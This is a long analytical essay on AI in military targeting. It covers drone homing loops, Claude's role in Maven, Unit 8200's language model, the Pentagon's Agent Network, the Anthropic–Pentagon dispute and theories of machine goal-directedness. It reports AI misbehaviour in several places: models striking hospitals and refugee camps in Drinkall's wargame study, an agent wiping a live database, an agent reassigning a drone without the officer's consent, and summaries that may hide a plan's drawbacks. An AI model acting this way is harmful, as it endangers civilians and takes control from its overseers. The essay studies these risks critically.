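Rosenblueth and colleagues also distinguish following from predicting. An amoeba follows a source by moving towards its current position, while a cat predicts where a mouse will be and runs there. CSIS lists anticipating a target's manoeuvres as something future drones could do, so the drones it described in 2025 were probably closer to following than predicting.

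The philosopher Richard Taylor thought these definitions far too loose. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he noted that if behaviour is any change in an object relative to its surroundings, a still object "behaves" whenever something moves past it. He also pointed out that the 1943 paper never defines "correlation", which ordinarily means only that two things stand in some mutual relationship. A stone that rolls downhill and stops against a fence has reached a relationship with the fence, but few people would say it was trying to. Taylor also argued that it is hard to say what a machine's goal is without implicitly assuming the purposes of the people who use it.

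In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, a reply to Taylor's criticism of their earlier paper, Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined a car following a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, quotes this passage.

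A driverless car chasing a man was a thought experiment in 1950, and it is now a fair description of a drone chasing a soldier. If the man runs left and the car turns left, the car has corrected its course, even without a driver. The example is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine can't have a purpose simply because it is a machine.

But the reply doesn't establish which goal the machine has. Suppose the man runs into a house and another man comes out in the same coat. A driver with a grudge would probably notice and wait, while a mechanical car that follows the coat would run down the second man. The two cars behaved identically on the road even though their goals were different, so an observer who had watched only the road would have been wrong about the mechanical car's goal.

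The Lancet-3 raises the same problem. People who watched the first part of the video would naturally have said that the drone's goal was to hit the armoured vehicle, because that was what the drone's crew wanted. Taylor was right that we read our own purposes into machines, and Rosenblueth and Wiener were also right that the drone had some kind of purpose, though it may only have been to stay pointed at a patch of the picture.

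Kenton and colleagues' test is stricter than the 1943 definition. A homing drone, unlike the truck detector, responds when wind or a turning truck makes its error larger. But suppose a mechanic has reversed the controls, so that a command to turn left turns the drone right. A human pilot would probably work this out in a few seconds, much as the mouse learned about the ice. A simple fixed loop, like the thermostat connected to a cooler, can't adapt by itself. It would keep applying the same rule, and each correction would make the error worse until the drone flew off course.

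The drone also has no combat goal in any interesting sense. It would fly the same course to the same truck if it carried a food parcel instead of an explosive, whereas the pilot would want to know what it was carrying.

### Why the part that acts most directly is so narrow

A planner at headquarters can compare hundreds of targets, but somebody has to carry out the plan. A drone's steering loop carries out its own decisions, but it handles only one object for a few seconds, makes no plan and can't reassess the attack.

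Jamming makes the software necessary, but it also prevents the drone from receiving a new report from Delta or an order to stop, so the drone has little information beyond what its own sensors provide. It also has little to plan in 11 seconds, because the best way to hit the truck is nearly always to keep flying towards it. Most of these drones are destroyed in the attack, so armies want them cheap. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies train small AI models that can run on small, inexpensive chips.

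People also tend to automate the narrow task first because they can more easily check whether the software is doing it properly. They can see whether it is keeping a truck in the middle of the picture, but whether the truck is worth attacking depends on the commander's objectives, the law and the other people nearby. Ukrainian forces told CSIS that they want a person to keep making that decision.

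A system can operate by itself over a longer distance or for a longer time and still be just as narrow. In October 2026 a Ukrainian ground robot travelled 19 kilometres by itself on a supply mission near Kharkiv, the first such trip by its regiment, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026). That is dozens of times further than a drone usually flies after locking on, but the robot didn't have to decide whom to attack in order to deliver supplies.

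The narrow loop becomes dangerous when the situation changes after lock-on. Suppose the link fails, and the truck's driver then stops, gets out and raises his hands. The stationary truck is easier to follow, so the drone is more likely to hit it. A pilot with a working link could have steered the drone into a field. Developers could add a check that breaks off the attack if the object no longer looks like a truck, which might have stopped the Lancet-3 from hitting the debris pile. That check would not protect the driver, because his truck still looks like a truck. The software would also have to recognise a surrender and give it more weight than the error on the screen.

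## Language models and software agents in targeting

Unlike a truck detector or a solver, a language model can work with questions and instructions in plain words. An officer can ask it whether a truck's driver has surrendered, or tell it that a bridge now matters more than a fuel store. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The training penalty is the same −ln *p* as for the detector, but *p* is now the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and behave in ways they approve of. Claude, from the American company Anthropic, and OpenAI's ChatGPT both work this way.

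### Asking the map a question

Suppose an analyst wants to know which vehicles have visited a certain barn twice this week. Instead of setting the right filters on a map, the analyst can type the question into a language model, which turns it into a database search and writes an answer from the results.

According to CSIS, language models seem to add two main things to Maven Smart System. They let users ask questions in plain language, and they find broader patterns. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that the models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections from image recognition. He said they can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action, the military term for outline plans. An unnamed NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from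 image recognition.

Those figures measure speed, and a fast summary can mislead. Suppose a detector flags 40 launchers in a valley on Monday and 60 on Friday. If an officer asks what has changed, the model might answer that launchers are gathering there. But if drones spent 50% longer over the valley on Friday, the detector would flag about 60 even if nothing had moved. The model could catch this if it had the flight hours and checked them. An officer who reads only the answer doesn't see the 100 detections it summarizes.

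A different weakness of draft plans is that people can't inspect how the language model chose between them. The weapon-assignment solver ranks plans by a formula that people can read, including any penalty for civilian deaths, but a language model has no such formula. If it recommends a plan that would kill two civilians, nobody can look up how much weight it gave to their lives. Its explanation is also generated text and may not match whatever produced the recommendation. The best people can do is give it many test cases and count which plans it chooses.

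### Claude's part in Maven

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, and by spring 2026 Claude had powered all of Maven's language functions, according to CSIS. Palantir's documents describe a tool for analysing uploaded files, another called Agent Studio that provides assistants with access to an organisation's own information, and a third for building new functions without writing code. One purely clerical use is helping staff look up which intelligence they may share with allies.

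According to press reports, US forces used Claude through Maven in the Iran war and through another Palantir system in the capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

A point of interest differs from a target, because an officer has to develop it into a target and somebody has to approve it. But this distinction is easy to overstate, since the model can still narrow the sites that officers consider. If there are 1,000 sites in an area and the model flags 20, a busy officer will probably look at those 20, and any targets will come from them. The newspaper doesn't report how many of Claude's suggestions became targets. Anthropic couldn't supply that figure either, because it can't see what the military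 types into the model.

### Unit 8200's own model

Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, built its own language model. It trained the model on about 100 billion words of spoken Arabic from intercepted phone calls and text messages, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of an investigation by The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call. The unit couldn't rely on the internet, where most Arabic is in the formal written language. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, a former intelligence officer who worked on the model, told a conference that the team had tried to collect "all the data the state of Israel has ever had in Arabic".

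The unit wanted a chatbot that could answer questions about the people it monitors. The unit was reportedly still training the chatbot in the second half of 2024, and the investigation didn't establish whether anyone had put it to use. The army declined to discuss specific methods but said that its professional staff are integral to the intelligence process.

The army's older software couldn't tell whether *batikh* meant a bomb or a watermelon, but a model trained on millions of ordinary conversations might well be able to from context. However, its training rewards it for predicting what people say next, not for correctly identifying members of Hamas. If an officer asks whether the phone repairer is a member, the model may write a fluent answer even if no message in the files answers the question. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch called it "a guessing machine" and warned that its guesses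 could incriminate people. One source said the tools also helped track human rights activists and Palestinian construction in the West Bank, so the model's uses would extend beyond armed groups.

### From a model to an agent

A language model that answers a question and stops is still a decision aid. To build an agent, developers put the model in a loop with tools, such as a database search or a channel for sending orders to a drone. As *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes it, the model takes a goal stated in ordinary words, splits it into smaller tasks, uses a tool, checks the result and repeats the process if it hasn't met the goal, keeping a record of earlier steps.

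Suppose a relief truck left a depot at six in the morning and never arrived, and an officer types "Find the missing truck." The table shows how an agent might search for it.

| What the agent does | The choice a person used to make |
|---|---|
| Takes "find" to mean a photograph and a position accurate to 100 metres | What counts as success |
| Plans to check the driver's last phone signal, then the roads, then the garages | What to try, and in what order |
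| Reads the driver's messages and gives the north road a 70% chance and the south road 30% | How to interpret patchy evidence |
| Takes a drone off its watch over a bridge and sends it up the north road | Which other task can wait |
| Finds nothing and moves the drone to the south road | When to give up on an idea |
| Sees a white truck, then asks for a second camera because an earlier search mistook a milk truck for a relief truck | How sure to be, and which past cases matter |
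| Reports the position, and leaves out a similar truck parked on a farm | When to involve somebody, and what to tell them |

The move to the south road is sensible. If the drone spots a truck 80% of the time when one is there, the chance that the truck was on the north road and the drone missed it is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The chance that it was on the south road is 0.30. After the failed search, the probability that the truck is on the south road is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.14), or about 68%. The agent changed its action because of the result of its previous one, which the truck detector never does.

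The agent may make most of these choices as well as a tired officer would, and much faster. Its choice about the bridge is more worrying, because somebody may have been relying on that drone for a warning, and the officer who asked for a truck never agreed to give up the drone.

Small errors can also add up. If an agent makes 20 choices and gets each one right 98% of the time, it gets all 20 right in only 67% of searches. The agent can fix some mistakes by checking its results, but not those its checks miss, such as mistaking one white truck for another.

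If the officer instead types "Find the launcher that left the barn," the same loop runs without any changes by the developers, but the choice about how sure to be now helps determine whether someone's truck is nominated as a target.

### The Pentagon's Agent Network

The US military has been working towards such agents for some time. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a project that the Pentagon awarded in March 2025 to a team including Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. The system was meant to draft operational plans and test them in automated wargames, initially for the American commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific.

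In January 2026 the Pentagon published an AI strategy with seven "pace-setting projects". One would bring agents into battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy*. Days later, as Davidovic notes, the Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people command groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language.

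The agent project launched on 25 June under the name Agent Network. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name), says that agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. The two contractors are Palantir and Lumbra, which makes software that coordinates agents.

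The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The claim about striking is clear, but "select" is harder to interpret. If agents search 10,000 reports and show a commander three options, the commander selects one, but the agents have already discarded everything else. The January phrase also goes further than the June statement, because executing a kill chain normally includes the strike. The planners may have meant only that agents would pass on orders, or they may have narrowed the project between January and June.

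Some doubts about the project concern competence. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* quotes Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, who argues that a language model does a limited amount of computation for each piece of a word it processes, so it will go wrong on tasks that need more. This is a weak objection to agents because a model can write out more intermediate steps or hand the hard part to an ordinary program, such as a weapon-assignment solver.

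Supervision looks like a bigger problem. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, said he had seen them do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but he also pointed to a company whose agent wiped a live database. A Pentagon intelligence security official who doesn't work on Agent Network described great enthusiasm for letting staff build their own agents. The official conceded that tracking each agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible.

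The June announcement promises testing "throughout development and fielding", so it isn't evidence that any command had used the network in an operation. Later news concerns other kinds of work. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the US Army's cyber command was expanding its use of agents to run and protect networks, and that one task force had "mapped out" an entire protection team made up of agents. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to its general-purpose AI portal, which already had Google's Gemini.

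### Does a person still decide?

Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, thinks agents of this kind can't be justified for combining intelligence or managing battles where lives are at stake, because the features that make them useful also take the important judgments away from people.

Davidovic identifies four such features. Initiative lets an agent gather more evidence without going back to a person, so the agent also determines when a person gets involved. Interpretation lets it make sense of messy reports, but it is hard to find out how the agent did so. Goal pursuit lets it split a commander's intention into smaller aims and reorder them as things change, but the result may no longer be what the commander meant. Memory changes the context in which it reads the next order, so it may respond differently to two situations that look the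 same to an observer.

Nearly everyone who negotiates over military AI wants to keep people involved. The draft text of the main UN talks on autonomous weapons calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Diplomats disagree about what that requires, so Davidovic proposes, as a modest minimum, that a person's judgment should be part of the explanation of why an attack happened. If an agent chose and interpreted the evidence, Davidovic thinks the explanation lies mostly with the agent.

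Davidovic considers three replies. One is that people exercise judgment earlier, when they design and test the agent. Davidovic accepts that this can count for some systems, but thinks that when an agent rewrites its own plan, the developers' intentions are too far removed from the result to explain it. Another reply is that people could supervise the agents as they work. Davidovic answers that nobody could follow so many steps in real time without help from another AI system, and that the supervisors would then be judging whether the software was behaving normally rather than whether a truck was a launcher.

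The most common reply is that an officer still approves the strike. Davidovic compares this officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police left out his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but anyone explaining the charge would look at what the police left out. The comparison also fits Lavender, where officers approved names without seeing the evidence behind them.

But the comparison also reveals a gap in the argument, because the police officer who left out the alibi was a person, and commanders have always depended on evidence that others selected. Davidovic could answer that an analyst at least exercises human judgment and can be questioned about it. That is a fair point, though people in the old system did not always exercise much judgment. An agent that found the analyst's forgotten note about the school at Minab and showed it to commanders would have given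 them more evidence to consider.

Davidovic also says that if developers wrote explicit rules for when to consult a person, a language model would still have to interpret them. But an ordinary program can enforce some rules without that interpretation. For example, it can block additions to the target list until an officer signs, whatever the model writes. The officer may still sign without being well informed. Davidovic's own recommendations include parts of the loop that no model interprets, so the disagreement may be small.

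Davidovic's case is mainly conceptual, but how much judgment people lose can partly be measured. An army could take a random sample of an agent's recommendations and give a second team of officers all the underlying evidence. If the second team decided differently in one case out of five, the agent's choice of evidence would clearly be determining many attacks. Davidovic's worry would be much weaker, at least about safety, if the team decided differently in only one case out of 500.

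### Language models in simulated wars

Drinkall, at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested what OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 do when they choose the targets themselves. In each simulation, one model played six invented countries in a 14-turn air conflict. Each turn, every country could choose up to three of 30 actions, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, ten set in each of three regions: the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

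Fifteen of the 30 actions were strikes. Five were on military targets, five were on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power plants, which serve both soldiers and civilians, and five were on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall counted the strikes in each category and gave each dual-use or civilian target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on three real attacks of that type. The estimates ranged from 5 deaths for a bridge to 221 for a residential area.

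| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any civilian strike | 66.7% | about 33% | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

All three models struck civilian sites. The average expected deaths per dual-use or civilian strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns of the conflicts to 27.7 in the last five.

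Six countries with three actions on each of 14 turns can take 252 actions in total. A program choosing at random would make about 42 of those civilian strikes, so even LLaMA-3.1 avoided them most of the time. The same failure rate is more serious here than in a spam filter, because each failure might be an attack on a hospital.

In simulations with any civilian strikes, each model averaged around five (the second row of the table divided by the first). Simulations with Gemini-2.5 included civilian strikes much less often than those with LLaMA-3.1, but had about as many when they did. One possible reason is retaliation, since the same model was playing every side.

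Drinkall interprets the results cautiously. Half of the options were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression. The casualty figures are rough, and there was no human comparison group, so nobody knows how officers would have played. The setting is also quite different from Maven, where a model helps an officer who has lawyers and a no-strike list. The list of actions labelled each target correctly, so the simulation tested whether a model would knowingly choose to hit a hospital. At Minab, the people who ordered the strike reportedly thought they were hitting a naval base.

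The difference between models is more likely to carry over than the exact rates. Gemini-2.5 made about a quarter as many civilian strikes as LLaMA-3.1, a gap unlikely to be due to chance, although GPT-4o wasn't clearly different from either. Gemini-2.5 was the newest of the three, but three models are too few to show a trend. All three are now old, so anyone considering a current model would have to rerun the test, preferably on the version the military would use.

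Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon in the winter of 2025–26 that training and testing Claude had convinced the company that the model wasn't safe to use for lethal autonomous warfare. That opinion helped start one of the biggest disputes so far between an AI company and a government.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Unlike a detector's threshold, they were not built into the software, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

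In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. The January strategy then required officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract within 180 days. The argument was therefore about whether the company that trained a general model or the government, within the limits of the law, specifies what the model is for.

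Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet do autonomous killing reliably, and that surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, replied that no company should hold a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Hegseth's objection has some force, since a commander under missile attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. However, Judge Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits.

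On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke a law that could force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the military six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the label. The war with Iran began the next day, while Claude was still running in Maven. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

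Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August the district court in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticism and had no real grounds to think the company would sabotage its own model. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company.

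The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached the opposite conclusion on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had stayed within his authority, because balancing the risks of new technology was part of his job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it.

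Supporters of the Pentagon say the California ruling missed the practical problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a system a mission depends on. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker reason to ban defence contractors from all business with the company, as Hegseth's February announcement did.

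The disputed terms mattered less for targeting than the size of the argument suggests. Anthropic's terms allowed a model to suggest points of interest to an officer who then nominates a target for someone else to approve, since this isn't autonomous warfare. "Any lawful use" allows it too. Neither wording specifies what level of confidence the model's suggestions must meet, how old its data may be or how long the officer should spend checking.

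### Dispositions the military did not choose

A general-purpose model has habits that its developer trained into it for other customers. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution meant to shape the model's character and values (Özden 2026, *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*). In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. A refusal that makes sense for an anonymous member of the public can be a nuisance to a disease laboratory, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

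The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. Judge Lin found that the company had no way to do this, because a deployed model doesn't change and the military tests each new version before using it. But any language model, including those that replace Claude, can still behave unexpectedly in a situation that nobody tested, even if the model never changes. At a hearing in May, Judge Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

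The January strategy bans models with "ideological tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. But all further training favours some responses over others, and a model trained never to refuse an order also has a disposition. Armies can try to choose these dispositions. Scale AI adapted Meta's Llama 3 for military planning and sells it as Defense Llama, and Unit 8200 trained its model on the conversations the unit cared about. Even then, nobody can list a model's dispositions as they could list the 38 classes of Maven's first detector. Drinkall found that models from Meta, OpenAI and Google would bomb civilians in a wargame, which the companies presumably never intended.

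## Do any of these systems pursue a combat goal?

When a language model plays a country in a wargame and orders an air strike, most people would say that it is trying to win. Few would say that of a truck detector, and people might disagree about a homing drone. There are three precise accounts of what it takes to have a goal, and they don't always lead to the same conclusion about a system.

### Three accounts of having a goal

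Under the test for agency used so far, which comes from Kenton and colleagues, an agent would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. Their formal version separates events from the rules that produce them. In the mouse example, the events are which way the mouse sets off, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese. The rules include how slippery the ice is and how the mouse chooses. An experimenter changes one rule, gives the mouse time to learn about the change, and watches whether its way of choosing changes too.

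The same experiments can show what an agent wants for its own sake. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to care about the ice. This shows that it wanted to reach the right-hand square only for the cheese. If the mouse still responds to changes in the cheese after the experimenter has cut off everything the cheese leads to, it wants the cheese for its own sake.

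In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account, the "intentional stance", a system has a goal if treating it as having one predicts its behaviour well. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) summarises the view as holding that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among *n* options, it is

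score = max over β of the average of [ln q_β(*d*) − ln(1/*n*)]

Here *d* is the option the system takes, and q_β(*d*) is the probability of that option, predicted from the assumed goal. This probability is proportional to e^(β × U), where U is how well the option serves the goal and β is the system's competence. When β is zero, the predicted behaviour is random, and when β is very high, the system is predicted to pick the best option nearly every time. The observer uses whichever β predicts best, so a clumsy agent can still score above zero.

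Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and can go either towards it or away from it. If it always goes towards the cheese, the goal predicts every move with certainty and the score is ln 1 − ln ½ = ln 2, or about 0.69. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. One that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + ln 2, or about 0.19. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because that pattern is just as unlikely to be chance.

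MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system always scores zero for an outcome it can't influence, and found that easy goals give lower scores. In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a goal beside a cliff while the wind pushed it about. The best policy's score fell from 37.8 when one square counted as the goal to 18.9 when four did. (These scores are larger because they add up over many moves.) A vague goal such as "damage the enemy" would also be hard to detect, because so many different actions in a battle would achieve it.

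### The truck detector's misleading score

Oddly, this measure gives the truck detector a positive score for a combat goal. Suppose half of all trucks are launchers, the detector classifies each kind correctly 80% of the time, and the army strikes every truck the detector flags and no others. The goal "destroy launchers and spare other trucks" then predicts the detector's choices exactly as well as the cheese predicted the third mouse's. The detector scores 0.19, and a perfect detector would score 0.69.

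Now suppose the army sends food parcels to the flagged trucks instead. The flags no longer affect whether any launcher survives, so the score for the combat goal drops to zero, although the detector itself has not changed. The combat goal fitted the detector only because of how people used its flags. The description "it labels trucks correctly" predicts the detector's output equally well in both cases.

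MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this kind of weakness in their score, which covers only the conditions in which somebody observed the system. They suggest that experiments like Kenton and colleagues' might separate true goals from ones that only happen to fit the observed behavior. The accounts therefore work best together. An observer can use Dennett's approach to propose a goal, then change what the system's actions do and check whether the goal still predicts how the system acts.

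### Is the goal only in the observer's model?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. They say a score measures only how well an observer's formal model fits the system, and several models may fit. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The Lancet-3 that hit a pile of debris raises the same problem, because an observer couldn't have tested the description "keep this patch of the picture centred" without first thinking of it.

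They also point out that the calculations quickly become intractable when agents react to each other. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may walk away as a bluff, and the other has to guess whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. This kind of deception is routine in war.

Examining a system's software can't yet establish whether it pursues a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned, but that program did no better than chance. Xu and Rivera had more success with Meta's Llama 2. Their classifier could tell whether a version of the model had learned from every word of a text or from only one or ten. But detecting how a model was trained falls far short of identifying a goal.

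Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score can only compare descriptions somebody has thought of, but some descriptions are still better than others. After the switch to food parcels, "it labels trucks" is a better description of the detector than "it destroys launchers", whoever is watching. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions and don't apply the measures too widely.

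### The accounts applied to six systems

The table separates adaptation during use from changes people could make by retraining or redesigning the system, because a frozen system generally stops adapting. The fourth column uses Dennett's account and MacDermott and colleagues' measure to assess whether a combat goal still predicts the system's behavior better than simpler descriptions do when the effects of its actions change.

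| System | Adapts in use? | How people could adapt it | Does a combat goal predict it best? | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck detector | No | New labels | No, "labels objects" does better | Whether strike results affect retraining |
| Person-scoring model | No | A new list of members, or feedback | No, "ranks people by likeness to the list" does better | How the army trained Lavender, and on what feedback |
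| Fusion map | No | New rules for merging reports | No, "estimates what is where" does better | How Maven came to recommend the Minab site |
| Weapon-matching solver | Only if somebody enters new numbers | A new formula | Yes, if people enter targets and weapons | The formulas in real tools |
| Guided drone | To wind and turns, but not to reversed controls | New control software | No, "keeps a patch centred" does better | The steering code, and how any drone picks its own target |
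| Language-model agent | Yes, within a task | Further training | Only while it has a combat instruction | Tests of any military agent |

All six pass Kenton and colleagues' test if one includes the people who build and retrain them, but so would a thermostat.

The solver is the clearest case of a combat goal on Dennett's account. With two weapons and two targets there are four plans, and a solver that always finds the best one gets the maximum score of ln 4, or about 1.39. The description "it leaves as little target value as possible" is also a literal statement of the formula it solves.

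The solver is a borderline case on Kenton and colleagues' test. When a clerk kept swapping the two weapons, it went on printing the same plan because it had no information about the swap. But the test allows an experimenter to inform the system, as they would a person, and if somebody enters the swapped probabilities, the solver prints the swapped plan at once. Whether the solver has adapted or a person has adapted it depends on where one draws the solver's boundary, and Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the model includes. The solver optimises a combat objective but doesn't pursue it, because it seems fairer to credit the adaptation to the solver together with the person who had to notice the clerk's mistake.

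Better control software could make the drone more of an agent. Miehling and colleagues note that some advanced robotic grippers adjust their own policy when one of their fingers becomes less responsive. A drone that similarly detected and adapted to reversed controls would pass the test for steering, but its goal would still be to keep a patch of the picture centred.

The language-model agent is an exception to the rule about frozen systems, because new information can reach it as text. If it is told that the north road has flooded, it can plan another route without any change to its internal numbers. Miehling and colleagues call this contextual adaptation. They rank it below a person's ability to rethink a whole strategy, but it may be enough for a single mission.

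Whether the scoring and fusion systems pursue a combat goal depends a great deal on what their developers reward. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to stop recommendation programs from manipulating people by rewarding the programs for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. They found that this may not help, because if developers built the model from users' past behaviour, any change in how people respond to recommendations will change the model, and so change what the program learns to recommend. Davidovic notes that developers could in theory train a fusion system on simulated commanders, so that it learned to bring up whatever the simulated commanders marked as important, though enough clean data probably doesn't exist. Such a system could learn what sways commanders before any real commander used it.

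### "The systems are tools"

People who call these systems tools can argue that every combat goal in the chain belongs to a person, for the following reasons. A combat goal belongs to whatever selects actions for their effects in war. The detector, the scoring model and the map select no actions. The solver and the drone work towards numbers or objects that people gave them, and a person approves each strike.

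Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the general case for tool AI in the early 2010s, using Google Maps as an example. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, quotes his argument at length. Google Maps scores the possible routes and shows the best one, which the driver can ignore. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky thought it was a category error to say that a tool like Google Maps "wants" something.

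This fits the weapon-matching solver almost perfectly, and it explains why the same solver could search for a lost hiker. The premise about approval is weak, because the difference between showing a plan and carrying it out often depends only on what people do once the plan appears. If staff compare several plans and reject many, the solver is a tool. If an officer approves its first choice within seconds, and approval automatically sends the order, the same solver is doing most of what an agent would do. The display can also influence the decision. Gwern credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with the point that a summary may leave out a plan's most important drawback or present the plan as attractively as possible.

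Defenders of the tool view are right that a hurried officer is still a person and that people chose the target values, so the goals came from people. But a system can pursue a goal that somebody else chose, as a hired killer does. The tool view is therefore right about the detector and the map, but it gets weaker as approval becomes a formality.

### "The organisation is the goal-seeker"

On another view, combat goals belong to the whole system of people and software. An army changes what it does when the effects of its actions change. For example, Ukraine's defence ministry raised the points for killing soldiers, and US Central Command tightened its procedures after Minab. The whole system therefore passes the test that most of the software fails on its own. Since the software gets its direction from that system, on this view a detector no more has a combat goal of its own than a soldier's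 eye does.

Kenton and colleagues give an example that supports this view. In a common design for learning programs, a critic aims only to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and an actor tries only to do whatever the critic rates highest. Together they pursue reward quite effectively, but someone who treated the actor as a passive mechanism would wrongly conclude that the program isn't trying to influence its reward. A targeting cell works in much the same way when software rates people and officers act on the ratings. Miehling and colleagues also think that a system can have a kind of collective agency even if its parts are much simpler.

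This argument also applies to armies that use no AI. The Allied bomber forces of 1944 studied their results and changed their plans, so they pass the test too. Passing it shows that an army has combat goals, which is already known, but doesn't show what the software contributes.

The formal method can also classify two agents as one. Kenton and colleagues applied it to a game in which a person and a robot share a goal but make separate decisions, and it assigned every decision to a single agent, which they count as an error. If a similar method classified an army and its software as one agent, that might only be because both served the same aim.

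Real armies do not have a single aim either. Before the strike on Minab, some staff were warning about old data while others were demanding more targets. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues more generally that a system composed of rational agents need not maximise any one thing.

One can still answer the question about software by changing one part at a time. If an army kept its staff, rules and threshold but replaced the scoring model, it would probably attack different houses, and the software would account for the difference.

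### "The tools are turning into agents"

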